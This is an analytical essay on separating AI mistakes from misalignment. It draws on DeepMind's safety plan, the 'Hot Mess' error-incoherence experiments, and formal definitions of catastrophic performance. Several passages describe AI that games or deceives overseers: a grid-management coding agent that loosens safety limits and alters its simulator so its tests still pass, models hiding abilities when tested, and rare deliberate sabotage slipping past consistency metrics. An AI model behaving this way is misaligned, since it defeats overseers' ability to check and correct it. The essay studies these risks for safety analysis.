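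Carlsmith concentrates on objectives because he is worried about AIs that seek power. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or to resist the people cleaning it up, whereas a capable AI with bad objectives might. He first put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% a year later. These estimates cover only disasters caused by problems with AI objectives, so a figure for all AI disasters would have to add those caused by error. But Carlsmith's contrast works better for a reactor than for a mistaken agent, since even the well-meaning climate AI has a reason to resist people until they convince it that it is wrong.

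Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to separate bad objectives from other faults, and a puzzle he credits to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano shows why. Suppose the stock trader gets every price movement backwards. While it holds those beliefs, its owner would be better off if it tried to lose money. In that sense, the AI is trying to do something its owner does not want. Like the equivalence assumption, the puzzle substitutes a change in goals for a change in beliefs. But this works only while the error lasts, because an AI that wanted to lose money would start doing so as soon as it learned to read the market correctly.

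Christiano proposed in 2018, and repeated in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, that an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what people want it to do. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples when the employer prefers oranges is still aligned, because the assistant was trying to get what the employer wanted. An aligned AI could overlook a terrible side effect, or build a second, unaligned AI while trying to help. Christiano preferred this narrow definition partly because he thought that correcting an AI's errors was less urgent than getting its motives right, and that it probably required different techniques.

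An AI's motives can be hard to separate from its beliefs when those beliefs are about what people want. An AI might infer people's wishes from their behaviour using a bad theory of how people behave. If the theory were bad enough, the AI could devote itself to something nobody had ever wanted while still trying to serve people. This AI is aligned under Christiano's definition, but an observer might find it hard to distinguish from one with a goal of its own.

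Under all of these definitions, a harmful outcome does not by itself show that an AI was misaligned. Großmann defends this point by comparing it with negligence law, which judges an act by what somebody could have known at the time. Suppose an AI had invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2000. If Transformers later did severe harm, a test based only on results would classify that AI as misaligned, even if it had done exactly what people wanted. Großmann argues that if every bad result counts as misalignment, the word becomes an untestable explanation for any failure. An analyst can still use an informed counterpart to model a harmful AI, but should not cite the harm as proof of what the AI valued.

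Researchers who study present-day AI agents already make similar distinctions. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes an agent that is supposed to free up storage space but deletes a company's main database. The fault is a single excessive action if the agent is still trying to free up space, but its objective has changed if it now aims to destroy data. In one scenario in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), an AI can use an override code that stops a person's rescue. The scoring rule counts the AI's action as harmful only if the AI understood what the code would do, so using the code in the belief that it would send help doesn't count, even if the person dies. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) filters out ordinary errors to find the safety problems that would remain even if the agents became more capable.

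### Why DeepMind leaves mistakes out of its plan

DeepMind separates mistakes from misalignment and leaves mistakes out of the rest of its plan, mainly because they involve no adversary. A misaligned AI may look for gaps in its safeguards, as a human attacker would, but an AI that is wrong about a power line has no reason to. Engineers can therefore use standard practices such as testing, which have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. DeepMind expects these practices to work about as well for AI. It concedes that the record is good partly because it counts only significant harm to humanity, which few accidents of any kind cause. It also expects defences built to withstand attackers to catch mistakes.

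DeepMind counts harm as a mistake only if it follows from a fairly short series of outputs, so the category is narrower than it may seem. Harm from a climate AI that released particles for years because of a false rainfall model might not qualify. It also would not fit easily among the structural risks, since correcting that one AI would have prevented it. DeepMind acknowledges that its four groups overlap and do not cover everything.

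DeepMind thinks severe harm from mistakes is most plausible in scientific research and military settings. In research, an AI might develop a dangerous technology without realising the danger. For example, an AI might have created mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, if scientists had not already warned about it. In military settings, the stakes are extreme and competition could lead people to deploy an AI despite the risks.

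DeepMind suggests four remedies for mistakes. Much of the answer is to make AI more capable, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information. Developers can also keep AI out of situations where a few wrong actions could cause severe harm. The leaders of the United States and China, for example, have affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A third remedy is a shield that checks each of the AI's actions before it takes effect, like the one that helped keep an AI-controlled data-centre cooling system within safe limits. Finally, developers can introduce an AI in stages and fix problems before mistakes could do more harm, as makers of self-driving cars have done.

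Keeping AI out of dangerous situations is sensible advice, but it may fail for military AI, because the competition that makes military AI dangerous also gives each side a reason to ignore the advice.

### When a remedy for one makes the other worse

Making AI more capable could backfire if the AI is misaligned. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish harms of incompetence from harms of misdirected competence, which an AI causes by being good at something people do not want it to do. A predictive policing system that has learned shallow or biased associations from its data does harm through incompetence, whereas an AI could take over the world only if it were highly competent.

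Their example of a conflict is hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. People who worry about misinformation want models to hallucinate less. But researchers who fear a takeover may object to making models more competent without other safeguards. A misaligned model that better understands its situation, including when people are testing it, could use that knowledge to evade oversight or hide its abilities.

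In the earlier example, preventing two-thirds of a climate AI's fatal errors cut the total risk of disaster from 5% to 3%. If the same improvement also made an indifferent AI twice as likely to get its plan past the overseers, the risk from indifference would rise from 2% to 4%, returning the total to 5%. An analyst who had merged the two risks would see no change, and would miss that the developer should now spend less on checking the AI's data and much more on checking its honesty.

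Nobody has yet shown how large this effect is. Jha and colleagues propose experiments to measure how much reducing hallucination increases the abilities an AI would need to deceive its overseers. They also note that greater ability in one area does not always mean fewer errors in another. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, for example, hallucinated more than its earlier GPT-4.5, even as training improved models' scores in mathematics.

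The word "alignment" can hide the conflict. According to Jha and colleagues, many machine-learning researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does what its users ask, so any failure to do that, including an honest factual error, counts as misalignment. By this definition, a model that hallucinates less is better aligned, whatever else it can now do.

A remedy for misalignment could also cause mistakes. One of DeepMind's defences against a misaligned AI is to restrict its access. If the restrictions cover information, the AI has less context to work with, and DeepMind attributes many mistakes to missing context. It gives the example of a medical AI that reads only digital records and so misses what the staff tell one another aloud. The restrictions may still be worthwhile, but to decide, a developer has to know whether misalignment or mistakes are the greater danger.

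### Whether ordinary safety engineering is enough

DeepMind's claim that ordinary practices can deal with mistakes has outside support. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, agrees that when there is no intelligent adversary, people can use the AI's intelligence as well as their own to fix its errors. But he expects AIs to keep making increasingly important mistakes for a long time, and thinks somebody will need a plan for them.

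The comparison with human mistakes depends on people having time to notice when something goes wrong. DeepMind's own assumptions cast doubt on this. The company sees no fundamental barrier to AI exceeding human abilities, and it expects supervision to become harder as the gap widens, especially given the speed and scale at which machines operate. It therefore plans to use AI to help oversee AI. DeepMind develops that plan for misalignment, but a mistaken AI can act just as fast as a misaligned one.

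AI errors are also more likely to coincide. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines a separate DeepMind safety argument, gives this as one reason AI systems differ from human employees. Suppose 1,000 human operators each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a signal. On average, ten will misread it, and the other 990 can help contain the damage. If 1,000 copies of one AI always read the signal alike, there is a 99% chance that they are all right and a 1% chance that they are all wrong. The average number of errors is still ten, but when errors occur, no copy is left to notice them. The review adds that AIs may produce more output than people can realistically check, and that human checkers get tired of alerts and come to trust the machine too much.

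An automatic shield can keep up with a fast AI, but somebody has to define what counts as safe. Engineers know what temperatures a data centre can tolerate, but nobody has a list of safe limits for a compound that has never existed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that traditional safety assurance depends on engineers having analysed all the hazards, which they cannot do when the AI discovers something new. Großmann describes an AI that helps a drug company adjust how two proteins bind. The work seems harmless, but an undiscovered pathogen might depend on a closely related interaction, in which case the same capability could help somebody do harm. A shield could not block the work on those grounds until people knew about the pathogen.

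Großmann also cites a 2021 proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no general procedure can decide whether an action will cause harm. The proof rules out a universal shield, but a shield could still be reliable for a restricted system such as data-centre cooling.

Introducing an AI in stages works well if early failures are small and reversible. A self-driving car can crash on a test track without endangering the public. But even a small first release of a self-replicating organism, such as mirror life, could cause a disaster. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off switches and rollbacks may not work for AI agents, and that some actions may be impossible to undo.

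Aviation shows that ordinary safety engineering is effective but depends on past accidents. An automatic system on Boeing's 737 MAX pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. On two flights the sensor readings were false and the pilots could not stop the system. Both planes crashed, killing more than 300 people. In DeepMind's terms the cause was extrinsic, because the software responded to its data as its designers had intended. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second crash. An industry can learn from its accidents this way, but DeepMind says developers cannot wait to observe severe harm from AI before deciding how to prevent it.

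Good safety engineering also requires more than testing the product. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that components can interact to cause accidents even when each one meets its specification. The review of DeepMind's safety case notes that industries such as aviation and nuclear power never treat product testing as sufficient, and that developers also need sound procedures and organisations. DeepMind's claim is therefore most convincing for something like a power grid, where engineers know most of the hazards and can repair the damage, if the whole operation is well run. It is least convincing for new technologies, one of the two settings that DeepMind singles out.

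People who check an AI's work may also come to share its errors. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) considers safety engineers who start from an AI's list of hazards. They may focus on the dangers listed and overlook the ones the AI missed. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes human judgement as fast becoming the weak link in oversight, and warns that training can teach an AI the errors people make under time pressure. If a hurried reviewer approves a plan that would endanger the monsoon, and developers train the next AI on that approval, that AI may come to believe such plans are safe. The false belief would then have an intrinsic cause, and DeepMind would have to treat it as misalignment.

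## The case that errors are the larger danger

DeepMind leaves mistakes out of its plan because it thinks they are unlikely to cause severe harm. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues place almost the opposite emphasis. They ask whether a very capable AI will fail by steadily pursuing a goal nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Their experiments lead them to expect more of the second kind of failure. An analyst who agreed would have little use for an informed counterpart, because an AI that fails differently each time does not behave like an agent with any one set of values.

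The idea began with a survey of 15 people by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by how well a single consistent goal could explain their behavior. Entries ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. A survey this small mostly records opinions, so the paper tries to measure the same thing in AI systems.

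### Splitting error into bias and variance

Statisticians divide a predictor's average error into a part that recurs and a part that fluctuates:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the right answer and the predictor's average answer. Variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate the two by training a system many times over. Hägele and colleagues instead take one trained model and give it the same task again and again, changing only the random seed and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. They then define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

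error-incoherence = total variance ÷ total error, each summed over all the tasks

At 0, the model makes the same errors on every attempt. At 1, all of its errors are inconsistent.

On programming tasks, each attempt is scored by unit tests, which are small automatic checks on code. Suppose two models each write a program 30 times, and every version is run through the same ten tests. Model A always fails the same two tests. Its error is 0.2, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. Model B fails each test in six of its 30 attempts. Its error is also 0.2, but its average score on every test is 0.8, so its bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The other 0.16 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.16 ÷ 0.2 = 0.8. Running the model again will often fix a failed test for Model B but never for Model A.

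The two models are equally unreliable, so error-incoherence shows only what kind of errors a model makes. A better model can easily have higher error-incoherence than a worse one.

### What the experiments found

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of hard science problems, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. They also fixed real software bugs from the SWE-bench collection and answered questions meant to reveal worrying attitudes, such as unwillingness to be switched off. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times, enough for stable estimates.

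The clearest finding is that, on every kind of task, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning the models did or the number of actions they took. When repeatedly asked one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain this result. To control for it, Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much less consistent in their errors. This comparison is better, but it doesn't rule out another explanation. On some questions, a long argument can make several wrong answers look plausible, while a short argument could support only one. The inconsistency would then come from the question rather than from the model's reasoning becoming less coherent.

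By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with a larger reasoning budget are better at going back and correcting themselves, but they could not confirm this because the companies do not publish how the budgets work.

The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors from both bias and variance. On easy questions, variance fell faster than bias, so the remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster and the remaining errors became less consistent, although that trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed roughly the same pattern on MMLU, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest group. In a summary they revised after criticism, Hägele and colleagues call the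 relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

Hägele and colleagues also used an artificial task to test whether a model learns the right goal before or after it learns to pursue a goal reliably. They wrote a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function, and trained small models of different sizes to imitate it. Each model then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points. The models always chose their most likely output, so variance here means scatter between starting points, not between repeated attempts. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers infer that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to carry out a long series of steps towards it.

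If powerful AIs developed in the same order, they would have roughly the right goals but make mistakes in pursuing them. But every training example in this experiment pointed towards the correct goal. Developers who want an AI to care about people have no such set of perfect examples, so we can learn little from the experiment about how often real training gives an AI the wrong goal.

A final experiment tested averaging as a remedy. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged. For example, if a model has bias² of 0.04 and variance of 0.16, averaging eight answers cuts the variance to 0.02. Total error then falls from 0.2 to 0.06, and error-incoherence falls from 0.8 to about 0.33.

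Averaging works less well on actions, because an agent often cannot reset the world and try again. A climate AI can run its rainfall forecast eight times before it decides whether to release the particles, but it cannot release them eight times and average the results. Averaging could therefore catch erratic planning but not an erratic release.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like an industrial accident. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

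### A consistent error need not be a preference

Error-incoherence distinguishes steady failures from unsteady ones, not preferences from mistakes. The first climate AI cares about the people under the monsoon but trusts a bad rainfall model, while the second knows the risk and hardly cares. Both would release the particles on every attempt, so both would have an error-incoherence of 0. Hägele and colleagues say that failures dominated by bias correspond to systematic misalignment, but a lasting false belief produces bias just as a bad goal does.

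Lasting false beliefs seem to be common. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 billion to 70 billion on a set of science questions. As the models grew, errors that varied between attempts fell sharply, while errors that a model repeated on each attempt stayed about as common or increased slightly. Hägele and colleagues similarly found that larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. A developer who looks for errors by asking a model the same question several times will therefore miss a larger share of them as models grow.

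A model can also be consistent without being reliable. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently language models used a concept when producing answers and when judging them. The more consistent models tended to be more vulnerable to known mistakes.

Variable behavior can hide a consistent purpose. A good poker player bluffs at random, so two games played with the same skill and aim may look quite different. A commenter made this point in response to *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM's critique on the forum LessWrong.

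RobertM mainly objects to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent cannot pursue a plan, but a model can have very high error-incoherence and almost never fail. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of a millionth. Nearly all of its error is variance, but it might still competently pursue goals of its own. In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors accepted that the term had caused confusion and suggested the more exact "cross-sample error-consistency". The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI.

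Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He argued that people would be much better off with RobertM's imaginary model, because any unwanted goal it pursued would differ between copies and change over time. He also rejected the charge that the paper ignores deceptive AIs. A deceptive AI would keep bringing about a particular unwanted outcome, so its failures would count as bias.

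That answer holds for an AI that misbehaves regularly while researchers are measuring it, but not for one that misbehaves rarely. If a model fails a test with probability p, its error is p, its bias² is p² and its variance is p − p², so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. An AI that deliberately sabotages one attempt in 100, chosen at random, therefore scores 0.99, the same as an AI that fails by accident just as often. An AI that misbehaves only when nobody is testing it makes no errors during testing, so there are none to classify.

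The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the finding on model size. If a model's failures are spread evenly over the tests, making them rarer raises its error-incoherence, even if nothing else about them changes. This is less of a problem for the finding on reasoning length, because the models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest.

Hägele and colleagues point out another limit. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what its training rewarded and what the designers wanted. The second gap was negligible in their experiments because the tasks had correct answers or clear targets. They worry that it would come to dominate where designers have specified an objective badly, because greater ability would shrink every other source of error without correcting the objective.

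If a faulty objective contributes 0.01 to a model's error and everything else contributes 0.19, the objective accounts for 5% of the total. If greater ability reduced everything else to 0.001, the objective would account for about 91%. The paper by Hägele and colleagues is therefore not a general argument that misalignment matters less than error. It makes one kind of misalignment look less likely, where a model steadily pursues a goal that its training never rewarded. The paper concludes that researchers should worry relatively more about the other kind, where a model learns exactly what its designers mistakenly rewarded.

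### Whether greater ability removes errors

The experiments date from the summer of 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the 2023 essay that reported Sohl-Dickstein's survey, gave a reason to expect fewer errors on long tasks. Developers train AIs to be useful, and an AI that cannot stick to a plan will struggle to compete in the market, just as it would struggle to take over the world, so training would favour both ability and coherence. Sohl-Dickstein replies that companies work hard to reduce the total number of errors but make no real effort to control how those errors divide between bias and variance.

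Research is a good test because it requires a series of decisions, each depending on earlier results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a powerful graphics processor and last up to 120 hours in all. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached scores comparable to the best expert attempt on each task with 2.3 times less computing, or 10 hours of processor time for every 23 the expert used.

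That figure is uncertain because the sample is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks. But an AI that lost its way on every long task could hardly have done so well. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores relative to the expert's have doubled more slowly, about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

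Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results, which made errors easier to correct. A model that misjudged an experiment could see the result and choose a better experiment. A climate AI could not correct itself this way about a rare failure of the monsoon, which it might observe only once. The results are good evidence that capable AIs recover from errors they can see, but *TasteVal* did not test how often they act on errors that feedback does not reveal.

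Models do less well on questions of plain fact. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions on which a model may say that it does not know. The firm's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. At maximum effort, the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement, but the newer model still guessed on about half of the questions it did not answer correctly. If a model with a rate of 51% answered 60 questions in 100 correctly, it would give about 20 false answers and admit ignorance on about 20.

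Knowing more and recognising the limits of one's knowledge seem to be separate skills. In September, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model far from the frontier. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy but answered only 67% of the questions correctly. Even a very small model can avoid false answers by declining to answer, while a very large one that knows a great deal can still make up answers when it doesn't know.

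A wrong guess in a quiz does little harm. But if a climate AI guessed to fill a gap in its rainfall data, it would acquire a false belief without noticing, and could then base an otherwise flawless plan on it. The firm's rates don't measure whether a model makes the same guess each time, so we can't tell from them whether such errors are bias or variance. They are evidence against the idea that ability alone will soon make factual errors negligible.

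### Catastrophe takes competence

Frequent errors may still not be the most dangerous ones. To take over the world, an AI would have to carry out a long plan while people tried to stop it. If the plan had 50 essential steps and the AI had an independent 95% chance of completing each, it would complete all 50 only about 8% of the time. An AI that was easily distracted would do worse. On this view, the failures that Hägele and colleagues expect would be common but do limited damage, and the lasting damage would come from the rare AI that could pursue a bad goal without faltering.

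Human history is a partial answer. A reader quoted in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* remarks that humans often sabotage themselves but still control the earth, and that the fate of gorillas depends on humans. An AI could likewise waste much of its ability and still have enough left to overpower people. It could also recover from failed steps, a possibility the 8% calculation excludes.

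*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund and colleagues, March 2026) gives the most developed version of the case for competence. It models a designer who has preferences about outcomes but cannot write them all down. The designer gives the AI a substitute objective, fixed in advance, that scores only outcomes, not how the AI brings them about. The AI understands its environment and picks the plan that scores best on that objective.

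Marklund and colleagues compare this AI with two others. One knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes, so it behaves effectively at random, like a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The other understands the world perfectly but maximises an objective that has nothing to do with what people want. A superintelligent robot like this might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two AIs.

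Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ p) × D(t, b)

Here t is the safety threshold. The benchmark b is close to the value people could expect from a capable AI with an unrelated objective (the average plus half a standard deviation). D(t, b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as b approaches zero. The term p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it tried. When p is small, most of the good outcomes a designer might list turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to include a great many alternatives.

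With t = 0.5 and b = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, a safe objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is small by the standards of AI training. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure because they suppose that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that a designer would need to describe millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that designers could never supply enough information depends on those magnitudes, which nobody has measured.

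The proof also assumes that people's preferences are independent of what the AI can bring about, and that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. A second theorem relaxes the last assumption by letting the AI generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little. A third, which they call Goldilocks' Law, shows that an AI with suitably limited capabilities can improve on the designer's starting point even with a poor objective. None of these results covers an objective that designers keep correcting. It is an open question how far they apply to present-day models, which companies train and then freeze.

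Their example of a catastrophe is a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards it for keeping power cuts low and passing simulated safety tests. Most cuts happen because protective systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading is too high, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes. Both changes raise its score, and together they risk an enormous blackout. An agent that acted at random would probably not get a single change accepted.

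This is a strong argument that incompetent AIs are fairly safe, but it does not show that mistaken ones are. The AI in the theorem has no false beliefs and the random one has no skill, whereas the first climate AI has both skill and a false belief. It can build aircraft, plan flights and spread particles evenly across the stratosphere. Its only error is about the monsoon, and its competence at everything else turns that error into a famine. A grid agent could likewise loosen the safety limits because it wrongly believed that the equipment could take the strain. Most catastrophes may require competence, but a competent AI can cause one by acting on a false belief as effectively as by pursuing a bad goal.

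Random behaviour is also safe partly by definition. Marklund and colleagues never set the threshold for catastrophe above the value of the best uninformed behaviour, so that behaviour cannot count as catastrophic. Whether random behaviour is harmless in practice depends on the surroundings. A robot flailing in an empty field will do less damage than one flailing in the control room of a chemical plant.

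### Measuring how bad an outcome is

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy later replaced their March definition, which depended on what a capable AI with an unrelated goal would achieve. They came to think a definition should not rest on facts so hard to establish. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), which they published in November, uses two reference points that do not depend on any AI's goals.

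Baseline value is what people can expect if nobody deploys the AI. Orthogonal value is what they could expect from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. Marklund and colleagues make orthogonal value precise by using the simplest course of events that a short computer program could describe, such as one in which every possible state of the world is equally likely. In the video game *Minecraft*, where players build cities out of blocks, this would mean filling the map with random blocks. That would destroy the city, but the result would be far from the worst possible, which for a designer with a phobia of spiders might be a city of giant spiders.

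A degree of catastrophe, written η and running from 0 to 1, places performance between these points. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

A robot that knocks over a vase leaves people slightly below the baseline, so η is close to 0. An AI that undid everything people had built would bring η to 1. In the paper's fully worked example, a simple grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An AI whose expected performance was 3.9 would destroy half of what people stood to enjoy, a catastrophe of degree 0.5.

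This definition doesn't mention competence or intent, so an error is as catastrophic as a bad goal that does people the same harm. Marklund and colleagues also concede that in some environments random actions could radically change the world for the worse, so a robot that acts randomly may not be harmless.

The definition uses expected performance, however, and averages can hide rare errors. Suppose an AI in the grid world has a 5% chance of blundering and reducing the value to 0, and otherwise leaves it at 7.8. Its expected performance is 0.95 × 7.8 = 7.41, a catastrophe of degree 0.05. If the AI instead raises the value to 9 whenever it doesn't blunder, its expected performance is 0.95 × 9 = 8.55. This is above the baseline of 7.8 and so not catastrophic under the definition, although the chance of ruin is still 5%. Analysts worried about accidents therefore need to know the probability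 of the worst outcomes as well as the average.

### When checks fail together

Whether occasional errors add up to a catastrophe depends heavily on whether they coincide. Suppose the climate AI proposes a release that would destroy the monsoon, and five copies of another AI must each approve the plan. Each copy has a 1% chance of missing the danger. If they fail independently, all five miss it with probability

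0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000000001

or once in ten billion. This is the situation in which a hot mess is reassuring. Each copy may be distracted from time to time, but they are most unlikely to be distracted together.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that training made all five copies indifferent to the people under the monsoon. If it did, all five approve the plan, so there is a 1% chance that every check fails. The same is true if there is a 1% chance that training gave all five the same false belief about rainfall. In either case, this failure is 100 million times more likely than with independent errors, and adding a sixth copy would not reduce the risk.

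An analyst who treats the shared false belief as a shared preference gets the right answer here. Treating independent slips the same way would overstate the risk of a joint failure by a factor of 100 million. Error-incoherence cannot identify preferences, but it helps show how much protection repeated checks can provide.

Real errors are likely to be a mixture of independent and shared ones. If only a tenth of each copy's failures came from a shared false belief, all five would still miss the danger about one time in 1,000. Using five different models instead of five copies should help, but perhaps less than we might hope. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

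## When a false belief and a different value lead to the same choices

An analyst can replace an AI's false belief with an altered value because an act's expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility in each state. If the AI considers a state half as likely but values everything that could happen in it twice as much, the products stay the same, so the AI makes the same choices.

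Suppose an agent gives a state the probability P, and the analyst wants to model it with a different probability, Q. The analyst multiplies every utility in that state by P ÷ Q. When the new agent works out its expected utility, Q cancels:

Q × (P ÷ Q) × U = P × U

If the analyst does this for every state, each act keeps its old expected utility, so the two agents rank the acts in the same order. But P ÷ Q usually varies by state, so the new agent may value the same outcome differently in different states. Economists call this state-dependent utility.

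### The climate AI in numbers

Suppose the first climate AI, which cares about the people under the monsoon, thinks there is a 0.001 chance that the particles will make the monsoon fail. It values a successful release at +1, a failed monsoon at −100 and doing nothing at 0. The release then scores

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100) = 0.899

which beats doing nothing, so the AI releases the particles. If the true chance of failure is 0.5, this is an error of fact. With the true odds and the same values, the release would score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−100) = −49.5, and the AI would leave the sky alone.

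The informed counterpart knows the chance of success is 0.5. To make it choose like the mistaken AI, the analyst multiplies the value of success by 0.999 ÷ 0.5 and the value of failure by 0.001 ÷ 0.5.

| | Mistaken AI | Informed counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the monsoon fails | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Value of a successful release | 1 | 1.998 |
| Value of a failed monsoon | −100 | −0.2 |
| Expected utility of the release | 0.899 | 0.899 |

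For the mistaken AI, a failed monsoon is 100 times as bad as a successful release is good. The counterpart considers the failure only about a tenth as bad as the success is good, so it gives the deaths 1/999 as much weight. The factor of 999 is the ratio between the two agents' odds, since the mistaken AI thinks success is 999 times as likely as failure and the counterpart thinks they are equally likely.

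The two agents also give equal scores to other releases that depend on the same uncertainty. The mistaken AI values a smaller release at 0.6 if it succeeds and −20 if the monsoon fails, so it scores the release at 0.5994 − 0.02 = 0.5794. The counterpart, using the same two multipliers, values the outcomes at 1.1988 and −0.04 and also scores the release at 0.5794. Both agents prefer the larger release by the same margin.

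### The man with the sick wife

Economists first encountered this problem when they tried to infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept. A theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954 seemed to show how to do this, but in 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann wrote to him with an objection. *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) later appeared in a book by the economist Jacques Drèze.

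*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops at length an example from their correspondence that is now famous among decision theorists. Mr Smith, a surgeon, has a wife who needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Somebody who wants his expert opinion of her chances offers him bets on the result. He thinks survival and death equally likely, but he would enjoy money only half as much if she died. A prize paid if she survives is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to him, and the same prize paid if she dies is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

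An observer who assumes that Mr Smith values money equally whether or not his wife survives will conclude that he puts her chance of survival at two-thirds. A more optimistic husband, who did believe that and did value money equally in both cases, would place the same bets. If her actual chance is one-half, the optimist is like the mistaken climate AI and Mr Smith is like its informed counterpart.

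In another of Baccelli's versions, Mr Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that money would mean nothing to him. He would never bet on her death, so he would look like a man who thinks she cannot die. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, point out the same ambiguity. An agent that doesn't mind which prize it gets in some state may think the state is impossible, or it may value the prizes equally there. Similarly, a climate AI that had ruled out a failed monsoon would act like one that didn't care about the deaths.

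Savage agreed that the problem was serious but told Aumann he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along", as Tsakas (2025) recounts in *Belief identification by proxy*. Some early theorists did not consider it a problem because, as Tsakas (2022) explains in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, the predicted choices are the same whichever pair of belief and utility a theorist picks. An investor who wants to know what a property expert really thinks about house prices has good reason to object, but an analyst who only wants to know whether an AI will release the particles has less reason to, provided that the estimate covers only choices to which the exchange applies.

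### An agent that cares too little

As long as both agents give a state some probability, P ÷ Q is positive, so multiplying by it can scale the values in that state up or down but can't reverse their order. The value for the failed monsoon goes from −100 to −0.2, which is still worse than the 0 for doing nothing, and the counterpart would still prefer that the rains came.

A single choice has many more possible explanations. Any agent that believes the true odds will release the particles if its values for success and failure add up to more than zero. An agent that values success at 0 and mass death at +5 would therefore release them, so one release could come from either carelessness or murderous intent.

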